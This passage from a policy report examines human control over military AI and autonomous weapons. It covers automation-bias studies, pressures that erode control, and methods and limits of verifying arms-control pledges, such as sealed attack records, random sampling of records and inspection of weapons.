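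Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. An AI system or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from nine countries.

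In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of following it and civilians had an 18.2 percent chance.

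The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their first answer.

The paper credits military education for the cadets' better results but cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task before any advice, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the civilians, who had taken the test three years earlier. One result relevant to training is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested. This is sensible as long as someone tells officers honestly how well a system has performed.

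Senior officers also have doubts about full autonomy. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated fictional AI systems that differed in nine features, including precision, purpose and expected casualties. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Average trust was 0.47 for the systems expected to kill the most civilians, and trust was higher when international rules governed the technology. According to Lushenko, a separate study of senior British officers found broadly similar concerns. But the trust officers say they have in fictional systems is weak evidence of what they would do with real ones during a war.

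Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the only one of these experiments that included people from China and Russia. They gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States and Britain, though the Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. They estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after its advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures measure reliance rather than error. They suggest that a little knowledge of AI can make people rely on it more, which is a reason to be wary of short training courses.

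These studies weaken the claim that a human check on software will inevitably become a formality. But they do not reproduce the conditions in an army that sets a daily quota or tells its officers to trust the system, as some Israeli officers said happened with Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, but they agree that an order to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves would be the organisation's failure, not the operator's. If the Israeli officers are right, their army had chosen not to check, so its promise of independent human examination was not sincere at that time. By contrast, the Patriot crews lost control even though their commanders were trying to keep it.

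### Why militaries want control for their own reasons

Armies had reasons to control their weapons long before anyone negotiated about AI. Commanders want weapons that work and subordinates who obey, and they want to avoid accidents that kill their own troops or start a war. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* adds that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data tends to be scarce, so better predictions should increase the need for people to decide what to do with them.

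The response to the second Patriot shootdown shows how much defensive capability a military will sometimes give up. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for batteries to get permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The order was a costly signal in Fearon's sense, although the Air Force meant to protect its pilots, not to send a signal.

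But self-interest protects some people more than others. If an air-defence battery shoots down a friendly jet, the pilot's own service demands an investigation, whereas the family of someone killed because an analyst approved the wrong name on a target list has no such influence over the army that attacked. Armies can therefore be expected to take more care with air defences than with targeting software. The Pentagon's directive fits this expectation, since it regulates weapons but apparently not targeting software.

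### How speed, jamming and rivalry wear control away

Control can weaken without anyone deciding to abandon it. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to do targeting work with 20 people. Kahn and colleagues compare its performance with that of a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller team is much more efficient, but it has far fewer people who could notice that a building has become a school.

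Software also influences which options a commander considers. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the software highlights a single building. The commander can still refuse, but the software has already determined which options appear on the screen. Even an officer without automation bias could be misled this way.

Shereshevsky worries mainly about lawful strikes. The law allows armies to attack military targets but does not oblige them to, and in the past they often held back because they could not find or strike every target. Once software supplies far more targets, destruction could grow enormously even if every attack were lawful. One remedy he discusses is to presume that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He presents his argument as theory and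 leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would show more restraint without the software.

The war in Ukraine has shown that jamming adds to the pressure to reduce human control, and rivalry can make restraint look naive. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that in a June 2025 Commons exchange, a member quoted the British defence review's warning that competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". A minister who believes this could sincerely prefer more human control but still approve weapons that have less.

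### What evidence would settle the argument

The two arguments predict different behaviour.

| What to observe | If militaries hold on to control | If pressure wears it away |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each target as proposals increase | Stays level, because the army adds reviewers | Falls |
| Proposals that reviewers reject | Rejections rise when the software performs badly | Rejections stay rare even then |
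| Rules after an accident | Stay strict for years | Relax when attention fades |
| Weapons under jamming | Use cables or relays, or stop attacking | Choose targets without a link |
| Exceptions to the rules | Stay rare | Become routine |

The evidence so far is mixed. The Patriot restrictions lasted for years, but they came only after the US Army had ignored an earlier warning. Russia uses drones on fibre-optic cables, which keep the operator in control, but according to Ukrainian investigators it also uses drones that cannot receive an order to stop. The most useful figures would be review times and rejection rates, which none of the five countries publishes. A low rejection rate would not by itself show that a commitment was insincere, because it could also mean that the software had improved.

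Secrecy distorts the comparison between states. The proposed cut to the American test office counts against the United States only because the budget request is public. China could have made a larger cut without any outsider knowing. Russia's conduct is partly visible because Ukraine recovers its drones, while China has not used such weapons in a comparable war. The officers and cadets in these studies served in the American, British and Israeli militaries, so there is no similar evidence on the Chinese or Russian militaries.

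Openness can also be given too much credit. Branislav Slantchev notes the common view that democratic leaders can signal their intentions more credibly because their politics are open to challenge. They do have that advantage when a legislature can punish a broken promise, but it is small when the promise is as vague as "appropriate" human judgment. Publishing a directive is also much easier than obeying it. More openness could also put a state at a military disadvantage. *Decoding Intentions*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists the tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. For example, a state that published how its drones behave without a radio link might be telling an enemy when to jam them.

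An "absent" grade for China or Russia therefore means that the evidence is missing, not that their officers care less about control. Other governments still have reason not to rely on the promise. To earn their trust, a state can release evidence that doesn't reveal how its weapons work, such as the number of proposed targets its reviewers rejected in a past campaign.

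## What an agreement could verify

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement rather than taking its word for it. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a practical standard set by Paul Nitze, a former American deputy secretary of defense. Inspectors should detect a militarily significant breach in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit, even if they miss lesser ones. Human control is hard to verify even by this standard, because it depends on software, procedure and an officer's attention, none of which a satellite can photograph.

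### Why missiles are easier

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how inspectors under New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, counted the re-entry vehicles on deployed missiles and the nuclear weapons on bombers. An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles was harder to verify because it banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, because their warheads were arranged differently, a physical difference that a software update could not change.

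The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, as Lawfare points out. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for ICRAC, write that changing modes could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They consider it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expect states to reject the search needed to check as far too intrusive. Even if inspectors read all the code and found nothing, the owner could change it the next day.

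Procedure and attention are even harder to inspect, because an officer who studies a target for ten minutes can use the same screen and press the same button as one who glances at it for 20 seconds.

An American commission on AI concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons is "currently technically unverifiable", according to Lawfare. The commission was right that complete proof is not currently possible, but partial checks are more feasible than it suggested and can be enough to meet Nitze's standard.

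Much of the recent research on verifying AI agreements is about large-scale AI rather than autonomous weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible target of regulation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers large-scale development and deployment. Large AI models need data centres with thousands of chips, which outsiders can find and monitor, but a limit on data centres would not affect the small, cheap computer in a Molniya drone.

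### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose to check the attack instead of the weapon. Their system would show afterwards whether a person had ordered a particular strike:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands given, and codes that identify the operator and the commander. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls.
2. When the operator orders the attack, a device called a "glass box", whose design is public, computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short string of characters that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The box stores it with the time.
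3. A second box on the weapon notes when it fires and receives the hash from the console. The order must come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes and check the boxes. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for its record and compares it with the hash.

If the stored hashes leaked, the time stamps would show how often and at what hours a state attacks, although Gubrud and Altmann write that a leak would reveal only "strings of gibberish". An opened record would reveal much more, including what the weapon's sensors can see, though the state could disclose only selected parts.

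A hash proves that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was true. A state could let software choose the target while the camera films a soldier's hand resting on the controls, or launch weapons from a console it never registered. A loitering munition also destroys its box when it strikes, so only the evidence from the console survives.

The larger obstacle is political, because the system is built on the rule that a person must select each target, which none of the five governments accepts for every weapon. All five do accept limits set before launch, and the same technique could seal those. An officer would record the search area, time limit and target type, and investigators could later compare them with the place and time of the strike. If a munition sent to hunt radars hit something five kilometres outside its search area, the sealed order would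 be evidence that it had exceeded its limits.

Someone also has to request the record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand inspections of each other at short notice, but no such inspection has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, observes that states do not request these inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. It proposes automatic triggers for inspections under a future AI treaty. Selecting records at random would also avoid the problem, because no one would have to accuse the United States or Russia of a violation.

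### What a random sample can show

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every attack, and a share *p* of attacks lacked approval. If inspectors draw one record at random, the chance that it is in order is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* records are all in order is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5 percent of attacks lacked approval, inspectors who checked 59 randomly chosen attack records would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unapproved attack. The table shows how many records they would need to check for the same chance at other rates.

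| Share of attacks without approval | Records needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |

These numbers barely change whether the army carried out 1,000 attacks or 100,000, so inspectors can check even a large campaign with a small sample. But finding approval for all 59 attacks in a sample does not show that every attack in the campaign had it. If 50 of 1,000 attacks lacked approval, inspectors who sampled 59 would still miss all 50 about one time in 20.

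The calculation also assumes that the records are complete. If the army never files the 50 bad ones, inspectors will find no violations even if they read all 950 that remain. They would need a separate count of attacks, for example from munitions stocks or satellite images of damage, to notice that records were missing.

Forgery weakens the method more gradually. If inspectors recognise only one forged approval in ten, the share of records with a detectable violation falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Checking the same 59 records then gives them about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and they would need to check 598 to restore the chance to 95 percent.

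More records and better seals would not show whether officers checked the targets they approved. If an officer approves every name after 20 seconds, *p* is zero and inspectors will find no missing approvals in the sample. The treaty could require ten minutes of review and two independent sources per target, and inspectors could count the files that fall short, but an officer could leave a file open and look at something else. A better test would be to mix known false targets into the queue without telling the reviewers and count how many they approve, with a safeguard to keep these targets from ever reaching an aircraft. The result would show inspectors how carefully reviewers check targets, but it would also show a rival how easily they can be fooled.

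Daley (2026) examines this conflict between assurance and secrecy in *Proving the Negative*. Daley argues that the access that reassures one state can expose the other's secrets, and that better analysis makes even harmless-looking data revealing. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves the other state with more doubt and leads it to demand more access. Daley writes about monitoring AI training, but the argument also fits attack records well, since a few dozen could show how fast a headquarters works and which sensors it trusts.

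Governments can't use statistics to decide how much doubt is acceptable either. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments. The figure of 59 records likewise depends on governments first agreeing to look for a violation rate of 5 percent and to accept a 95 percent chance of finding it.

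### Inspecting the weapon and its tests

Inspectors could also read a weapon's test plans and results, or watch the tests. This works best where a rule describes what the weapon must do. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) identifies one such rule, the Pentagon's time limit on attacks. A tester can let the time run out and see whether the weapon stops or asks for further input. But the results also show the conditions in which the weapon fails, the information an enemy would most want.

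A state could cheat by bringing a specially prepared weapon to the test. Mittelsteadt suggests taking a hash of the approved code so that inspectors can later check whether a fielded weapon still runs it. This would catch a crude substitution, but the hash would also stop matching after every legitimate update, and inspectors couldn't tell from it what had changed. They would have to return every few weeks to check a frequently updated drone. A state that cheated more carefully might give the checking device a stored copy of the approved code while the weapon ran different code.

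To make inspections less intrusive, Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the part of the weapon that releases munitions. They would trace where an order to fire can come from. If it can come only from the operator's link, AI elsewhere in the weapon cannot fire. A software checkpoint could let a navigation program send coordinates to the release mechanism while blocking any order to fire from that program.

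This is probably the best available method for a weapon that is supposed to need a human order. Mittelsteadt concedes that most existing weapons are too interconnected to inspect this way, so states would have to redesign them. The method also covers only the weapon's side of the radio link, so inspectors couldn't tell whether an order from the ground came from an officer or from a program that clicks "approve" on the officer's behalf.

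Inspectors could instead look for AI chips, which requires no access to code. Mittelsteadt calls this method blunt, because ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones. An AI chip may also serve a harmless purpose, such as navigation. And a weapon like the Harpy can hunt radars without AI, so inspectors who looked only for chips could miss an autonomous weapon.

Governments would resist most of this. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, and nobody objected, according to the United Nations transcript.

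### Limits that outsiders can see

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests regulating features visible from outside, such as size, weight and payload. An inspector who knows a drone's battery and weight can estimate how long it can search and how far it can fly. Such an inspection reveals little that a rival could not learn from seeing the drone on public display.

Software mostly determines which types of target a munition can attack, but its sensors set some limits. A munition that carries only a radar receiver cannot search for people, whereas one with a camera can search for anything its software recognises. A ban on cameras in autonomous munitions would therefore use hardware limits to implement part of the ICRC's proposed rule against targeting people. But operators would also lose the camera view that could show them a clinic beside the target radar. Cheating would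 also be easy, because a workshop could add a camera or a larger battery after the inspectors had left.

An agreement could also require every such weapon to carry a radio receiver so that it can get an order to stop. A missing receiver would prove that the weapon can't obey such an order, although having one would not prove that it does. Ukrainian investigators reached that conclusion about Russian Molniya drones by examining wreckage, without any inspection agreement. In a war, captured weapons may be the most reliable evidence that outsiders get, although only after the attack.

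A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest rule to verify, and Lawfare's article calls it the best option for verification and international security. Bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible, and Gubrud and Altmann write that most such vehicles have no room for a crew. But the ban would also cover the remotely piloted drones that keep an operator in control until impact, and armies that depend on them will not give them up.

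### Exercises and incident channels

Confidence-building measures reduce the risk of war through openness and contact, without limiting weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly over each other's territory to collect data on military activities. For military AI, a state could invite foreign officers to watch a crew call off an attack or a targeting staff reject a bad proposal.

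The host would choose its best crew and easiest conditions, so guests would learn little about how a tired crew would perform in the third week of a war. They could still confirm that an abort function exists and that soldiers know how to use it. The host would reveal some tactics and perhaps how its radio links work. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI and see confidence-building measures as a tool to use in the meantime.

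States also watch each other's military exercises without being invited. Gubrud and Altmann argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need large-scale tests that would be hard to hide. This is still a good argument for swarms of large aircraft, but a weaker one for cheap drones that an army can develop in combat. Ukraine, for example, learned about the autonomous Molniya from attacks on its cities.

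Incident channels, such as the one Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, involve no inspection, so the caller can lie. Sealed records would make an honest call more convincing. If a drone boat fired by mistake, its owner could open the sealed record, and a hash deposited before the crisis would show that nobody had rewritten it afterwards.

### Which national rules an inspector could check

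An inspector can check a rule if obeying or breaking it leaves a trace. The table pairs each government's vaguest wording with a more specific provision from its published position.

| State | Hard to check | Easier to check | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or stops or asks for input | Launch order and the weapon's log |
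| China | A banned weapon evolves beyond human expectations | People can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time | A demonstration, including under jamming |
| Russia | Each state chooses its "forms and methods" of control | An operator or higher-level system can switch the weapon off | A receiver and a demonstration |
| Israel | The analyst examines the basis for a target independently | An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each take a separate decision | Target files with names and times |
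| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Staff record where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible | The project's records |

The vagueness of the main phrases is only part of the obstacle to verification. All five positions contain at least one provision an inspector could check, but most of these provisions are internal rules or diplomatic statements, and no government has to prove to another that it follows them.

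The easiest things to verify are not always the most important. A British project team could keep perfect records of an arrangement that gives the responsible officer too little time to decide. An Israeli target file could show separate approvals by three named people, all based on the same unexamined score. If a treaty rewarded only good records, armies would improve their records but not necessarily human control over their weapons.

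The Geneva text describes autonomous weapons by what they can do, so a state trying to show that its drone falls outside the description might have to prove that the drone's software has no autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann consider this practically impossible. A rule about how a state used the drone would be easier to audit, but only after an attack.

Governments also disagree about whether human control is a duty. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in the 2025 talks Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regarded human control and judgment as an implicit requirement of international humanitarian law, while the United States considered them useful guidance for complying with it. On the American view, an inspector who found no human control would not necessarily have found a violation.

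### The nuclear pledge

An agreement could not rely on attack records to verify a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no attacks to sample, and proof that a machine had ordered a launch would come only after the attack. Inspectors would have to check in peacetime, inside some of a state's most secret systems.

The missile treaties offer little help, because their inspectors counted weapons and did not examine how a leader's order reaches the crews. To verify even the narrow promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024, inspectors would have to trace every route a launch order could take, and this would also show a rival which links to cut. The broader American, British and French promise of 2022 also covers actions critical to informing the decision, so inspectors would also have to see how officers use software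 in the minutes after an alarm.

Inspectors could perhaps confirm that a crew sits at the launch controls, but not that every launch has to go through the crew. If Russia let inspectors into the bunker of its Perimeter system, they could count the officers there and still not know whether the command rockets can launch without those officers.

Even without verification, a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is more believable than a similar pledge about conventional targeting, because a leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up the most important decision of the office. In a crisis, wanting to keep that decision might not be enough to make a leader honor the pledge. Governments could reduce the uncertainty a little by writing the pledge into law or specifying which stages of the decision it covers.

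Even a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use seems politically difficult. An international commission on military AI recommended one, but the summit that considered its report in February 2026 left the recommendation out of its final text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a research school in Singapore, adds that every nuclear-armed state either voted against the UN's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear risk or abstained.

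### Promises without inspection

The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023 lists ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training against automation bias, rigorous testing, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. Its description of AI includes software that generates recommendations, so, unlike the Pentagon's directive, it clearly covers targeting software.

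The declaration gives states no way to check one another's compliance. A state's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit its systems, and governments promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and they were planning three working groups. Such meetings can spread good practice, but the declaration does not require a government that ignored all ten measures to disclose it.

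The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have produced similar promises. The United States and China both endorsed the text of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither endorsed the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 states there signed at the time. The later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has 45 names, and the United Kingdom is the only one of the five countries in this report on it.

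Support fell as the texts became more practical. "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026) asks states to keep audit trails, set up incident reporting and consider digital forensics, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It says that decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgment. It also proposes information exchanges, joint tabletop exercises, visits to facilities and crisis communication between states. All of these are voluntary, and the visits and information exchanges must also be "consistent with national security".

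Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese scholar named Jin, who says China refused to join because it had doubts about vague principles and feared that the framework would entrench Western technological dominance. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but China's own proposal in Geneva also lets each state choose how to implement it.

Promises of this kind are common in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 have no oversight of any kind. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so even the United States and Russia, which have the most practice at inspecting each other,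 have lost their main way of doing so.

Rules can work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although these bans have no compliance measures. Wan and colleagues give another example, the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons, but Wan and colleagues argue that using them now damages a state's reputation.

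The Biological Weapons Convention is the main counterexample, because it has no formal verification and states have violated it. The difference is probably how much a state can gain by cheating. Few armies need dumdum bullets, while a secret biological weapon may look valuable to a government that fears its enemies have one. Drones that can keep attacking when their signals are jammed are also valuable, so the record of dumdum bullets is a poor guide to whether states would keep a promise about such drones.

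A better argument for the Political Declaration and REAIM is that they ask states to create the evidence any later inspection would need. An army that keeps no audit trail has nothing to show an inspector, even if it wants to cooperate. If Britain and the other endorsers start keeping such records for their own purposes, they could also run trials with each other to learn what a sealed record reveals and how easily someone can forge it.

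Scientists have worked on verification before states were ready to agree on a treaty. Daley recalls that the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that states later used to verify the nuclear test ban. Military AI changes too quickly for a project of that length, but a few friendly armies could try out sealed launch orders in a single exercise season. Their results would be available for the Geneva talks planned for 2027 and 2028. Those talks follow a November decision by the CCW's members to open what The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes as a path towards an international agreement.
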